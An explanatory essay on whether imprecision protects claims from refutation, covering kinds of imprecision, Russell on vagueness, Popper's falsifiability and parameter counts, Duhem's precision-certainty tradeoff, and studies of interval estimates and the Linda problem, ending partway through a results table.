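# Precise and vague claims: does imprecision protect a statement from refutation?

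## In what ways can a claim be imprecise?

A precise claim leaves little room for how things could be, as when an astronomer says that Halley's comet will return in July 2061. An imprecise claim, such as that the comet will be back before too long, leaves more room. To refute a claim is to show that it is false, by an observation or, in mathematics, by a proof or a counterexample. Doubting a claim, or pointing out that nobody has evidence for it, does not refute it. If the comet comes in October, the first claim is refuted, but it is much harder to refute the claim that the comet will be back "before too long".

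The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from its imitations, described vague prediction as a soothsayer's trick for escaping refutation, and he ranked theories higher the more they risk it. But philosophers of language distinguish several kinds of imprecision, and whether the trick works depends on which kind the soothsayer uses.

### One question, five answers

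The claim that a certain man is between 1.88 and 1.91 metres tall is fairly precise. It rules out nearly all the heights men have, and one careful measurement will show whether it is true.

Another witness answers "over 1.5 metres". Almost every man is over 1.5 metres, so the questioner learns very little, but the cutoff is exact and a tape measure can settle whether the answer is true just as quickly. A claim like this, with a clear meaning that allows many possibilities, is unspecific (philosophers also call it "general"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to "one of my sisters". Listeners may find this annoying, but they understand what it means.

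"Tall" is a different matter. Everyone agrees that a man of 2.05 metres is tall and that a man of 1.45 is not, but at about 1.80 metres people hesitate, and more measuring does not help them, because they know the height already. A claim is vague if it has borderline cases of this kind, where nothing settles whether it is true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* contrasts them with questions that only await better evidence. Some murder inquiries used to stall because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learnt that identical twins have different fingerprints. Nobody expects a discovery of that sort about the word "tall". (A minority of philosophers, among them Timothy Williamson, hold that "tall" does have an exact boundary, which we cannot know.)

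Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, represents "taller than 173 cm" and "tall" as two curves. The first is a step that rules out every height below 173 cm and keeps every height above it. The second gives the probability that a man's height exceeds the threshold for "tall", which varies around an average of 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. With these illustrative figures, the probability is 0.02 for a man of 170 cm, 0.5 at 180 cm and 0.84 at 185 cm. At 145 cm it is so close to zero that nobody would object to calling the claim false. "Tall" therefore carries information even though it has no sharp cutoff, because a listener who hears it shifts some probability from smaller heights to greater ones.

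A claim is ambiguous if it has two or more readings that amount to different claims, so that one reading can be true while another is false. Calling a man of 1.60 metres and 130 kilograms "big" is true if the word means heavy and false if it means tall. Most everyday words are imprecise in several ways at once. "Child", in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, is ambiguous because it can mean anybody's offspring or only young offspring. In the second sense it is also vague, because childhood has no agreed last day, and unspecific, because it covers both boys and girls.

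Because real words mix the kinds of imprecision, Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, separates them using three invented adjectives for whole numbers. A number is nice-1 if it is greater than 15 and not nice-1 if it is less than 13. Nice-2 has two definitions at once, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14". Nice-3 just means "greater than 15". The definition of nice-1 doesn't cover the numbers from 13 to 15, so it doesn't settle whether 15 is nice-1. The number 15 is nice-2 by the second definition but not by the first, and it is not nice-3. Fine concludes that a vague word, like nice-1, has too little meaning and an ambiguous word, like nice-2, has too much, while nice-3 has no defect of meaning, although it is true of infinitely many numbers.

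Not everyone draws these distinctions in the same way. Égré classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity in which the competing readings ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm") are close together, whereas the two meanings of "bat" are far apart. *Measuring vagueness and subjectivity in texts* (2023) counts even more as vague. It presents a program that scores a text by looking up its words in a list of vague terms, and the list includes "at most", although an "at most" claim has exact truth conditions. Much of this disagreement is about labels, but one underlying difference will matter. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by explaining which meaning they intended, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness points out, nobody can make "child" literally mean "under eighteen" just by intending it.

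The word "may" in "he may be tall" weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim without making "tall" any vaguer. Similarly, "probably 1.90 metres" is a weaker commitment to an exact figure, whereas "approximately 1.90 metres" makes the figure itself less exact. In *Hedging in discourse*, Peter van Elswyk explains such hedges as cancelling the implication that the speaker knows the claim to be true. Someone who says "The monstera wilted" implies that they know it, so "How do you know?" is a fair reply. That reply is odd after "The monstera wilted, I think".

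The same words do not always hedge, however. "The monstera might have wilted" is a cautious way of naming the monstera if the question was which plant wilted, but an unhedged answer about a possibility if the question was whether the monstera might have wilted. Similarly, "he may be tall", in reply to a question about a man's height, is normally a cautious "he is tall". If he turns out to be 1.45 metres tall, the claim put forward was false, and the hedge protects only the speaker, who never vouched for it. But if the question was whether he might be tall, judging by his shoe size, measuring him would not refute the answer, because his shoe size did leave that possibility open.

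| Answer | Kind | He measures 1.45 m | He measures 1.80 m | He measures 1.90 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "between 1.88 and 1.91 metres" | fairly precise | false | false | true |
| "over 1.5 metres" | unspecific | false | true | true |
| "tall" | vague | false | borderline | true |
| "big" | ambiguous | false of his height; his weight is another question | borderline for his height; his weight is another question | true of his height; his weight is another question |
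| "may be tall", as a cautious "he is tall" | hedged | false, but nobody vouched for it | borderline | true |

### Russell on vagueness

Bertrand Russell (1923) argues in *Vagueness* that all language is vague. Colours form a continuum, so a person who knows perfectly well what "red" means will hesitate to call some shades red. Similarly, a man who loses his hairs one by one ends up bald, but no single hair makes the difference, and Russell does not accept that each man in between must be either bald or not bald. Every word, on his account, has an area where it certainly applies, surrounded by a penumbra where its application is doubtful. He adds that a ban on using the word in the penumbra would also be vague, because the penumbra has no exact edge.

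Russell argued that even the units of science are vague. The metre was then defined as the distance between two marks on a rod in Paris at a certain temperature, but the marks had a width, nobody can measure a temperature exactly, and the rod was never equally warm throughout. The second was defined by the rotation of the earth, whose parts do not all take quite the same time to turn. Physicists have since redefined the second by the radiation of caesium atoms and the metre by the speed of light. But Russell also pointed out that every observation has a margin of error, which no new definition removes. He thought that calling an event one second long can only mean that no possible accuracy of observation would show it to be longer or shorter.

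On this view "between 1.88 and 1.91 metres" is much less vague than "tall" but still somewhat vague. Sorensen (1988), in *Precisification by Means of Vague Predicates*, argues against Russell that it is impossible for all of language to be vague. Arithmetic looks like an exception, since "prime number" has no borderline cases. Russell's point still holds for claims about measured things.

Russell's general definition covers pictures as well as words. He insisted that only a representation can be vague, not the thing it represents. In an accurate representation, each element corresponds to exactly one element of the original. In a vague one the relation is one-many, so several different originals could fit. A smudged photograph might equally show Brown, Jones or Robinson, and a small-scale map fits several slightly different courses of the same road. Vagueness is therefore a matter of degree,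 and a representation is vaguer when the things that fit it differ more.

Russell concluded from this that a vague belief need not be false, and is more likely to be true than a precise one because a wider range of facts would make it true. Someone who believes that a man is tall is more likely to be right than someone who believes that he is between 6 ft 2 in. and 6 ft 3 in. (the 1.88 to 1.91 metres of the example above). In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell compared a precise thought to a bullet and a vague thought to a lump of putty thrown at a target, which flattens out and probably covers the bull's eye along with everything else. But if the target is the fungus family and the bull's eye is the mushrooms, a thought that can only hit the target as a whole is of little use to a cook.

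Russell gave two different accounts of vagueness within a few pages. Early in the talk he distinguished it from generality. "This is a man" is general because Brown, Jones and Robinson would each make it true, and it is vague only because of certain prehistoric specimens about which the question "Is this a man?" has no definite answer. Later he called the smudged photograph vague because it fits several people, again Brown, Jones and Robinson. By that definition "over 1.5 metres" is vague too, although its boundary is sharp. Black (1937), in *Vagueness*, already thought that this confusion invalidated the definition. Williamson renewed the complaint in a 1994 book, also called *Vagueness*, writing that Russell "backslides" from his own distinction.

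Faulkner (2003) defends Russell in *Russell and Vagueness* by finding a subtler distinction in *The Analysis of Mind*. There a word is general when its user understands that it applies to many different things because of something they share, and vague when it in fact applies to many things that the user has not yet told apart. Vagueness is then a stage on the way from ignorance to knowledge, and it naturally resembles generality. *Russell's Leibnizian Concept of Vagueness* also defends him, using Leibniz's theory of perception to construct a single account that fits both the earlier and the later parts of the talk. Faulkner's reading explains well why Russell conflated the two notions. It explains less about the man of 1.80 metres, since we can know his height to the millimetre and tell him apart from everyone else in the room, and still have no answer to whether he is tall.

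The objection also changes what Russell's conclusion is about. He showed that unspecific claims are safer, and vague claims are safer only so far as they are also unspecific. "Tall" is more likely to be true than "between 1.88 and 1.91 metres" because it covers every height in that interval and many others, and its blurred edge doesn't contribute. "About 1.90 metres" is vague and "over 1.5 metres" is not, yet "over 1.5 metres" is far more likely to be true of a man picked at random.

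### Three kinds of protection

Imprecision might protect a claim from refutation by making it true in more cases. The claim that the man is "over 1.5 metres" tall escapes refutation legitimately, because he really is over 1.5 metres. Such a claim is still easy to refute when it is false, since a single measurement of 1.45 metres would be enough. It should therefore be assessed by how much it rules out.

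Borderline cases protect a claim in a different way, by leaving open whether it is true. Black compares "The hall was half full" with the statement that the ratio of people to seats was exactly one half. One extra person makes the exact statement false but not the ordinary one. When a man measures 1.80 metres, "he is tall" also escapes refutation, though not because it is true. This protection covers only borderline cases, and even there the speaker may have to stop making the claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone who concedes that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" concedes that they do not know it to be seaworthy. They ought to stop asserting that it is, even though nobody has refuted the claim.

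The remaining protection comes from reinterpreting the claim once the result is known. Suppose a witness calls a man big, the man turns out to be 1.60 metres tall, and the witness explains that "big" referred to his weight. An ambiguous word allows this without any misuse of language, because "big" can mean "heavy". With a vague word, the defender has to quietly change the subject by stipulating a meaning. For example, it is unclear whether cutting one head off a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. A speaker can seem to settle the question by ruling that "decapitate" means "remove a head", and listeners may mistake the ruling for knowledge of what the word already meant.

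Popper accused the followers of Marx of something similar. Their early predictions, such as those about the character of the coming social revolution, were testable, and events falsified them. The followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper added that a defender can always do this, but the theory loses scientific standing as a result.

Each kind of protection therefore needs a different remedy. Demanding a narrower range does not stop a witness from reinterpreting the claim afterwards, since he can still say that "between 1.88 and 1.91 metres" meant the man's height in boots. Making the witness write down the meaning beforehand prevents this, but leaves "over 1.5 metres" just as uninformative. A written rule that "tall" means "over 1.85 metres" removes the borderline cases, but only by replacing the vague claim with a sharper one that the witness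 may never have meant to make.

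## Why is a more precise claim easier to refute?

The claim that a man is between 1.88 and 1.91 metres tall is easier to refute than the claim that he is over 1.5 metres tall, in the sense that more heights would refute it. Any height that refutes the second claim also refutes the first, but a height of 1.70 metres refutes only the first.

*The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959; first published in German in 1934) uses the idea that more precise claims are easier to refute as the basis for a general account of how testable a theory is. It also tries to extend the account to claims where neither implies the other, but these attempts are less secure.

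### Potential falsifiers, empirical content and range

In Popper's account, a basic statement reports that something observable happened at a particular place and time, for example that it thundered in the 13th District of Vienna at 5.15 p.m. on 10 June 1933. The basic statements that contradict a theory are its potential falsifiers. Even a true theory can have potential falsifiers. "There is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo" is a potential falsifier of "All ravens are black" even if the zoo has never kept a raven. Popper thought that a few stray contrary reports were not enough to make scientists give up a theory, and he asked for an effect that others could reproduce.

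Popper defines the empirical content of a theory as the class of its potential falsifiers, which are the basic statements it excludes. His reason is that a theory asserts nothing about the basic statements it permits. Someone who claims that a man is over 1.5 metres tall has not claimed that he is 1.70 metres, only denied that he is 1.45 metres, 1.30 metres and so on. Popper wrote of the laws of nature that "the more they prohibit, the more they say". He calls the class of permitted basic statements the theory's range, and describes it as the amount of free play that the theory leaves to reality. Every basic statement belongs either to the content or to the range, so a theory can gain content only by losing range.

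"It will rain tomorrow or it will not" has no potential falsifiers and therefore no empirical content. The same is true of "There is a white raven somewhere", since no number of black ravens contradicts it. Popper similarly criticised the psychological theories of Freud and Adler, which he thought were compatible with any human behaviour. On his account, a theory also loses all its empirical content if its defenders rescue it from every contrary result by adding extra assumptions (auxiliary hypotheses).

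Popper's argument assumes that a claim has a definite class of potential falsifiers. "Tall" has no such class because it has borderline cases. The comparison still works in part, since every height that clearly refutes "tall" also refutes "between 1.88 and 1.91 metres". "Big" has a different class for each of its meanings, so no comparison is possible until the speaker chooses one. The argument therefore applies mainly to claims that are unspecific, rather than vague or ambiguous.

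### The subclass rule

Popper counts statement x as more falsifiable than statement y if the potential falsifiers of x include all those of y and some others. If the two classes of potential falsifiers are identical, x and y are equally falsifiable. If neither class includes the other, the rule does not rank the statements. Popper uses inclusion because counting potential falsifiers would not work, since any theory that has one has infinitely many. If a theory excludes white ravens, it also excludes a white raven on a rainy day, a white raven during a thunderstorm and so on. Mathematicians usually compare infinite collections by pairing off their members, and by that method these collections are all equally large.

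He illustrated the rule with four conceivable laws, in which "orbit" means a closed orbit:

- p: Any orbit that a heavenly body follows is a circle.
- q: Any orbit that a planet follows is a circle.
- r: Any orbit that a heavenly body follows is an ellipse.
- s: Any orbit that a planet follows is an ellipse.

A circle is an ellipse whose two axes are equally long, and a planet is a heavenly body, so p entails the other three laws. Both q and r entail s, but neither entails the other. Moving from p to q applies the same shape to fewer bodies, which Popper calls a loss of universality. Moving from p to r allows the same bodies more shapes, which he calls a loss of precision. Law s is both less universal and less precise than p.

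Four imaginary discoveries show what this means for refutation:

| Discovery | p | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planet has an egg-shaped orbit | false | false | false | false |
| A planet's orbit is a long, thin ellipse | false | false | could be true | could be true |
| A comet has an egg-shaped orbit | false | could be true | false | could be true |
| A comet's orbit is a long, thin ellipse | false | could be true | could be true | could be true |

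Only the egg-shaped planetary orbit refutes s. It also refutes the other three laws, because they all entail s, and a statement that entails something false is itself false. Every potential falsifier of s is therefore a potential falsifier of q and of r, and p has all the potential falsifiers of q and r, plus others. A planet on a long, thin ellipse refutes q but not r, while a comet with an egg-shaped orbit refutes r but not q. The subclass rule cannot rank q and r, because their sets of potential falsifiers overlap but neither includes the other.

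The four laws also show that how easily a claim can be refuted depends on more than its precision. Law q is as precise as p but harder to refute, because it covers fewer bodies. The rule that the more precise claim is easier to refute holds reliably only if both claims are about the same things and the more precise one entails the other.

### Why content and probability run in opposite directions

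A roll of 1, 3 or 5 would refute the prediction that a die will show an even number. Those rolls would also refute the prediction that it will show a six, and so would a 2 or a 4. If the die is fair, the first prediction has a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/6. Making a claim more precise removes some of the results that would make it true. This makes the claim easier to refute and also, as Russell noted of precise beliefs, less likely to be true.

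Popper uses "logical probability" for the probability that a statement has by virtue of its form, and he treats it as the complement of falsifiability. A tautology has a falsifiability of 0 and a logical probability of 1, a contradiction has the reverse, and every empirical statement lies in between. If one claim entails another, the laws of probability guarantee that it is no more probable than the claim it entails. "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" cannot be more probable than "It will rain on Friday", although a listener learns more from the first.

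Logical probability does not measure how well a claim has done in tests, and an improbable law can pass every test. Popper concluded that scientists who want theories with more content cannot also aim for highly probable ones.

### Counting free parameters

Inclusion cannot rank the hypothesis that an orbit is a circle against the hypothesis that it is a parabola, since neither curve is a special case of the other. Popper's other measure, the number of observations needed to refute each hypothesis, does rank them.

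Suppose an astronomer plots a planet's positions on graph paper and hypothesises that they lie on a circle. A circle has three free parameters, which the astronomer can set to fit the data: two for the position of its centre and one for its radius. Exactly one circle passes through any three points that are not in a straight line, so the first three positions cannot refute the hypothesis. They do fix the circle, however, so a fourth position either lies on it or refutes the hypothesis. An ellipse has five free parameters: two for its centre, two for the lengths of its axes and one for its orientation. The astronomer can therefore fit an ellipse to five positions, and only a sixth can refute the ellipse hypothesis.

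Popper calls this number of parameters the dimension, d, of the hypothesis. Refuting the hypothesis takes d + 1 positions, and in a 1967 note Popper proposed 1/(d + 1) as a measure of its content.

| Hypothesis | Free parameters (d) | Positions needed for a refutation | Content, 1/(d + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight line | 2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| circle | 3 | 4 | 1/4 |
| parabola | 4 | 5 | 1/5 |
| ellipse | 5 | 6 | 1/6 |

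Popper's figures of four positions to refute a circle and six to refute an ellipse hold for positions spread around a roughly round orbit, which is what an astronomer would normally have. He does not mention that fewer can be enough in other cases. Three positions in a straight line refute both the circle and the ellipse, because neither curve passes through three points on a line. Four positions refute the ellipse if one of them lies inside the triangle formed by the other three.

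Popper thought that this difference explained part of Johannes Kepler's success in finding the true shape of the planets' orbits. Kepler started with circles because he believed they were perfect, without considering testability. But the circle hypothesis was easy to refute, and Popper calls its refutation Kepler's "first real success". A more flexible hypothesis might have left Kepler with no result, because he had to calculate from a moving earth whose path he did not know. Popper admits that Kepler might have found his laws in another way, and a single case cannot show that starting with the most precise hypothesis is generally the best method. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a hypothesis with few parameters can be adjusted in only a few ways to fit data that should refute it.

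Popper acknowledges that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had already suggested in 1921 that a law is simpler if it has fewer adjustable parameters. But they gave simpler laws a higher probability before any evidence, whereas Popper gave them a lower one. His argument is conclusive if we compare "the orbit is a circle" with "the orbit is an ellipse", since a circle is a special case of an ellipse. It is less conclusive if we compare "a circle" with "an ellipse that is not a circle", because neither entails the other and the laws of probability allow either to be more probable. Popper answered by dividing graph paper into tiny squares and counting the possible orbits, of which far more are non-circular. But this shows that the circle is less probable only if every possible orbit is equally probable, which Wrinch and Jeffreys had no reason to accept.

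Parameter counts can also be a poor guide to how easily data could refute a hypothesis. The VC dimension, a measure used in machine learning and named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is based directly on the possible results. Suppose each hypothesis in a family marks every point on a line with a plus or a minus. The family shatters a set of points if every possible pattern of pluses and minuses on those points is produced by some hypothesis in the family, so that no result at those points could refute the whole family. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

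*Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) uses a family of sine waves to show how far VC dimension can differ from Popper's count of free parameters. Each wave labels a point plus if the wave is above zero there and minus if it is below. The family has infinite VC dimension, although its only free parameter is the frequency and Popper's count would therefore make it easier to refute than a straight line. If the points lie at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, then for every pattern of pluses and minuses there is a frequency that produces it, however many points there are.

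The sine waves can still be refuted at better-chosen points. No frequency makes the wave positive at 1, 2 and 4 but negative at 3. The signs at the first three points require the wave to advance by between 60 and 90 degrees at each step (ignoring whole turns), so after four steps it has advanced by between 240 and 360 degrees, where a sine is negative.

*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) makes this difference exact. It defines the Popper dimension of a family, given the data so far, as the size of the smallest set of further points that the family does not shatter. If this number stays finite whatever the data, an investigator can always find a finite set of observations that could refute the family, though they may have to choose the points carefully. If the VC dimension is finite, any set of points above a certain size will do. The paper proves that a finite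 VC dimension guarantees a finite Popper dimension at every stage, but that the converse fails. How easy a claim is to refute can therefore depend on whether the investigator gets to choose the observations.

### Why sharper claims need sharper measurements

A narrower claim has more potential falsifiers, but they are useful in practice only if instruments can detect them. Kepler's circular orbit for Mars disagreed with Tycho Brahe's observations by about eight minutes of arc, a quarter of the apparent width of the moon. Ptolemy's observations had errors of about ten minutes, so they could not have shown this. Kepler's ellipses are not exactly right either, because the planets attract one another and deviate slightly from them. Strictly speaking, then, law s is false, and so are p, q and r, but Brahe's observations were precise enough to refute q and not s.

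Popper argues that if the predictions of two theories differ by less than the best instruments can detect, no experiment can decide between them until the instruments improve. The limits of measurement give every theory some extra range, because a discrepancy too small to measure cannot count against it. He concludes that anyone who wants theories to be as testable as possible must also want measurements to be as precise as possible.

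The same limit applies to "between 1.8891 and 1.8892 metres". A tape marked in centimetres can still refute this claim if the man is 1.70 metres tall, but not if he is 1.892 metres. The extra decimals add potential falsifiers on paper, and nobody can look for them without a better tape. (Popper himself later warned against precision for its own sake.)

Measurements are claims with a range. Someone who reads a dial observes only that the pointer lies between two marks, and Popper notes that physicists therefore state an interval. Robert Millikan gave the charge of the electron as (4.774 ± 0.005) × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. Today's figure is about 4.803 × 10⁻¹⁰, which differs from his by nearly six times his margin. Because Millikan stated the margin, later physicists could tell that they had refuted his result and not just added decimals to it.

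An interval of this kind is useful only if its ends are much more precise than the measurement. If Millikan had been unsure whether his margin was 0.005 or 0.05, nobody could have said whether 4.803 contradicted him. Popper analysed each end as a far smaller interval, whose own ends are smaller intervals still. He thought this was why measurement is better than estimates by eye or ear. A musician can say how far out an estimate of pitch might be, but only vaguely.

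### More content without a better theory

Popper's argument works best where one claim entails another, but most rival claims are not related in this way. Suppose one witness says that a man is between 1.88 and 1.91 metres tall and another says between 1.60 and 1.80 metres. Most people would call the first answer more precise, because its range is three centimetres wide and the other's is twenty. The subclass rule does not rank the two answers, since a height of 1.70 metres refutes only the first and a height of 1.90 metres refutes only the second. To rank them we have to measure the widths in centimetres, and Popper held that any such measure contains an arbitrary element that does not come from logic.

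The width of a claim is also an unreliable guide to its risk. The claim that a man is "over 3 metres" tall has no upper limit and so allows far more heights than "between 1.88 and 1.91 metres", yet it is false of every man alive. "Between 1.74 and 1.78 metres" is much narrower than "between 1.95 and 2.05 metres", but it is true of many more men. When neither of two claims entails the other, how easily each can be refuted depends on where its range lies as well as how wide it is. Popper accepted that his rules left many pairs of theories unranked. In a 1972 note he added that we can compare the testability of two theories only if they address at least some of the same problems.

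A contradiction raises a different difficulty. By the ordinary rules of logic, "It is raining here now and it is not raining here now" entails every statement, including the denial of any observation report, so every basic statement is one of its potential falsifiers. Popper gives it a falsifiability of 1, higher than that of any empirical theory, and if science aimed only to exclude as much as possible, the contradiction would be the best theory of all. He rules it out by a separate requirement of consistency. He argues that this requirement resembles falsifiability, because a useful theory has to separate the observations it excludes from those it permits, and neither a contradiction nor a tautology does so. This is a good reason for the requirement, and it also means that excluding more is a virtue only in a theory that still permits something.

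Consistent theories can also have the wrong kind of content. Adding "and no swan weighs more than 30 kilograms" to Newton's theory of gravitation produces a theory that excludes everything Newton's does, and heavier swans as well. By the subclass rule, the combined theory is more falsifiable than Newton's. It also has more empirical content and a lower logical probability, but nobody would call it an advance in physics. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction.

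Popper's later work contains a reply, because by 1963 he was asking for more than content. He wanted a new theory to start from a simple, unifying idea that connects things nobody had connected before, as gravitational attraction connects planets and apples. He also wanted it to be independently testable, meaning that it had to predict something beyond the facts it was designed to explain. Popper saw that independent testability would not keep out irrelevant additions, because anyone can attach an untested prediction to a theory. He therefore also required the theory to pass some of its new tests.

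This last requirement removes additions that turn out to be false, but the swan clause is true. Once ornithologists have weighed enough swans, the combined theory has made a new prediction and passed the test. Only the demand for a unifying idea still excludes it, and Popper conceded that this demand was rather vague. We can't make it more exact by counting hypotheses, since any theory can be written as one long sentence or split into many. Popper thought he could analyse one part of simplicity, testability, but by that standard the theory with the swan clause is better. He correctly identified what is wrong with the clause, but he gave no way to measure it.

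His 1972 note helps a little more, because it makes content relative to a problem. A clause about swans adds nothing to a theory's content if the problem is the motion of the planets. But this does not exclude irrelevant additions from the same field. We could take Newton's theory and replace its predictions with the observed values wherever observations contradict it. The patched theory would be just as precise as the original and would agree with more of the evidence.

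The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell argues from cases of this kind in *Karl Popper, Science and Enlightenment* (2017). Physicists accept only unified theories, even though disunified theories with more empirical success are always available. Maxwell concludes that science assumes all disunified theories are false. Popper could reply that a patched theory predicts nothing new and so is no advance on Newton's. But that would not explain why physicists prefer Newton's theory to a version in which the force of gravity doubles next January, since both fit the observations made so far and rule out equally much.

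Their preference must therefore come from something other than refutability. A defender of Popper might call it a working rule about which theories to test first that assumes nothing about the universe. But a working rule needs a reason too, and the obvious reason to test the unified theory first is an expectation that nature is unified.

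## Must a claim give up certainty to gain precision?

A narrower claim is less likely to be true than a wider claim that it entails. More generally, the French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that precision and certainty sit on a "teeter-totter", where one can rise only if the other falls.

Duhem compared the laws of physics with the laws of common sense. Common-sense laws connect ideas such as "horse" or "carriage", which people form from experience without analysing them, and Duhem thought such laws very certain. A law of physics connects measured quantities, which represent real things only approximately. It predicts in much finer detail, but physicists have to keep revising it.

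The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Asking for More Than Truth*, compares a precise claim about lead with a vague one about peaches. "The melting point of lead is 327.7 degrees Celsius" applies to every pure sample without exception. "Peaches are delicious" means something like "most people enjoy a ripe, well-grown peach", so one bad peach does not refute it. Current tables put the melting point of lead at about 327.5 degrees, so Rescher's precise claim needs correcting, while the claim about peaches still holds.

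Rescher turns Duhem's balance into a formula, which he calls Duhem's Law:

security × definiteness ≤ constant

His example is a tree that looks about 25 feet tall. We can be quite sure its height is within 5 feet of that figure, virtually certain that it is within 10 feet, and completely sure that it is between 1 inch and 100 yards. He also concludes that ignorance can help people be right. Someone who has forgotten which state Seattle is in might guess Oregon if forced to name one, but will be correct if they say only that it is in the northwestern United States.

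### How much certainty a given width can buy

Rescher does not say how to measure security or definiteness. For an interval, an obvious choice is to measure security as the probability that the interval contains the true height, and definiteness as 1 divided by the interval's width. Their product is then the probability divided by the width.

Suppose the observer's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5 feet. The probability that the height lies in some interval is the area under the curve above that interval. This area fits inside a rectangle as wide as the interval and as tall as the curve's peak, so the probability is at most the interval's width times the peak value. Dividing by the width shows that the product of certainty and precision cannot exceed the peak value, which here is 1/(5√(2π)), or about 0.080 per foot.

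| Claim about the tree | Width | Probability | Probability ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ± 1 feet | 2 feet | 16% | 0.079 |
| 25 ± 5 feet | 10 feet | 68% | 0.068 |
| 25 ± 10 feet | 20 feet | 95% | 0.048 |
| 1 inch to 100 yards | about 300 feet | almost 100% | 0.003 |

With these definitions, Rescher's inequality is correct, and the constant is the height of the peak. But security and definiteness are not inversely proportional, although he also describes them that way. If they were, the last column would stay the same, but it falls by a factor of more than twenty. Only very narrow intervals come close to the upper limit.

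How much certainty a claim loses by becoming more precise therefore depends on the claim the speaker starts with. Narrowing the range from ±5 feet to ±1 foot reduces the claim's probability by more than three-quarters. Narrowing it from "1 inch to 100 yards" to ±15 feet makes the claim ten times more precise and lowers its probability by about 0.3 percentage points, because the tree is 99.7% likely to be within 15 feet of the estimate. A claim with a badly placed range can even become more precise without losing any probability, since "between 30 and 40 feet" is no more probable than "between 24 and 26 feet".

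Better evidence raises the ceiling. If the observer walks closer and halves the error to 2.5 feet, the peak doubles to 0.160 per foot. Assuming the best estimate is still 25, the claim "25 ± 4 feet" now has a probability of 89%, so it is both narrower and more certain than "25 ± 5 feet" was before. Duhem's balance holds for well-placed claims at a given state of evidence, but precision and certainty can both increase over the history of a science. Physicists now know the charge of the electron more precisely and more securely than Millikan did.

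The calculation also deals with intervals. A claim that the tree is *exactly* 25 feet tall names a single height, so its probability on this curve is zero. The same is true of a claim about the melting point of lead if we read it as strictly as Rescher does, without the margin that physicists usually state.

*Inferring accuracy for judges and items* describes five experiments that seem to show the effect of evidence. Participants answered general-knowledge questions with intervals that were likely to contain the answer. Those who gave narrower intervals were right less often, as Duhem would expect. But when questions were compared, the result was reversed, and intervals were right more often on the questions that drew narrower ones. This is probably because people know more about some questions than others, and on those they can give narrow intervals that are still likely to be right.

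When people know little, they may have no answer that is both certain and precise enough. Someone who wants to be 90% sure of the tree's height and to name a range of at most 10 feet can do both if their error is 2.5 feet, but not if it is 5. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants choose how precise an answer to give. Those with little knowledge often gave answers too precise to meet their own standard of confidence. They could avoid the conflict when "don't know" was an option.

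### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

Listeners seem to push speakers towards precision too. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes three studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations, and the correct answer was 159. Yaniv and Foster (1997) report that 90% of participants preferred the estimate "140 to 150" to "50 to 300", although only the second contained the right number.

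Yaniv and Foster explained such preferences with a penalty that has two parts:

penalty = error ÷ width + α × log(width)

The error is the distance from the middle of the interval to the truth. The first part of the penalty divides this error by the interval's width, so an error of 14 countries counts for a lot if the interval is 10 wide and for little if it is 250 wide. The second part penalises width, weighted by α. For "140 to 150" the first part is 14/10, or 1.4, and for "50 to 300" it is 16/250, or 0.06. With natural logarithms, the narrow estimate still has the lower total penalty if α is above about 0.4.

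The original data are lost, but Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, ran a similar experiment with 98 participants. Each imagined being a researcher who had asked two assistants for an estimate. Participants then learnt the correct answer and said which assistant had done better. When the question was how many members the UN has, 76% preferred "165 to 185", which misses the correct answer of 193, to "40 to 300", which contains it. Over all 20 questions, the penalty formula fitted best with α at 0.49, and it predicted the choices better than simple rules such as preferring whichever interval contains the truth.

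Participants did not always prefer the narrower estimate. The budget of the US Department of Education was 68 billion dollars, and 96% preferred the estimate "75 to 120 billion" to "95 to 110 billion". Both miss the true figure, but the wider one comes much closer.

*Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) suggests a possible limit to these findings. A wide forecast may look uninformative when issued but still look like the better forecast afterwards, because it covers more of what could have happened. This is hard to reconcile with the UN results, where the participants knew the right answer when they chose. The question asked may explain the difference, since people are more likely to think about usefulness when asked which assistant gave the better estimate than when asked whether a forecaster was correct.

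### The Linda problem

The participants in those studies could see that the narrow estimate was wrong and preferred it anyway. In other experiments, people seem not to notice that a more precise claim is riskier. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

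Of these students, 85% chose the second answer. That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their answer would be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling this out, or of making the logic easier to see:

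| Version | Participants | Favoured the more detailed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each claim, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Which would you bet on to win $10? | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each claim | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

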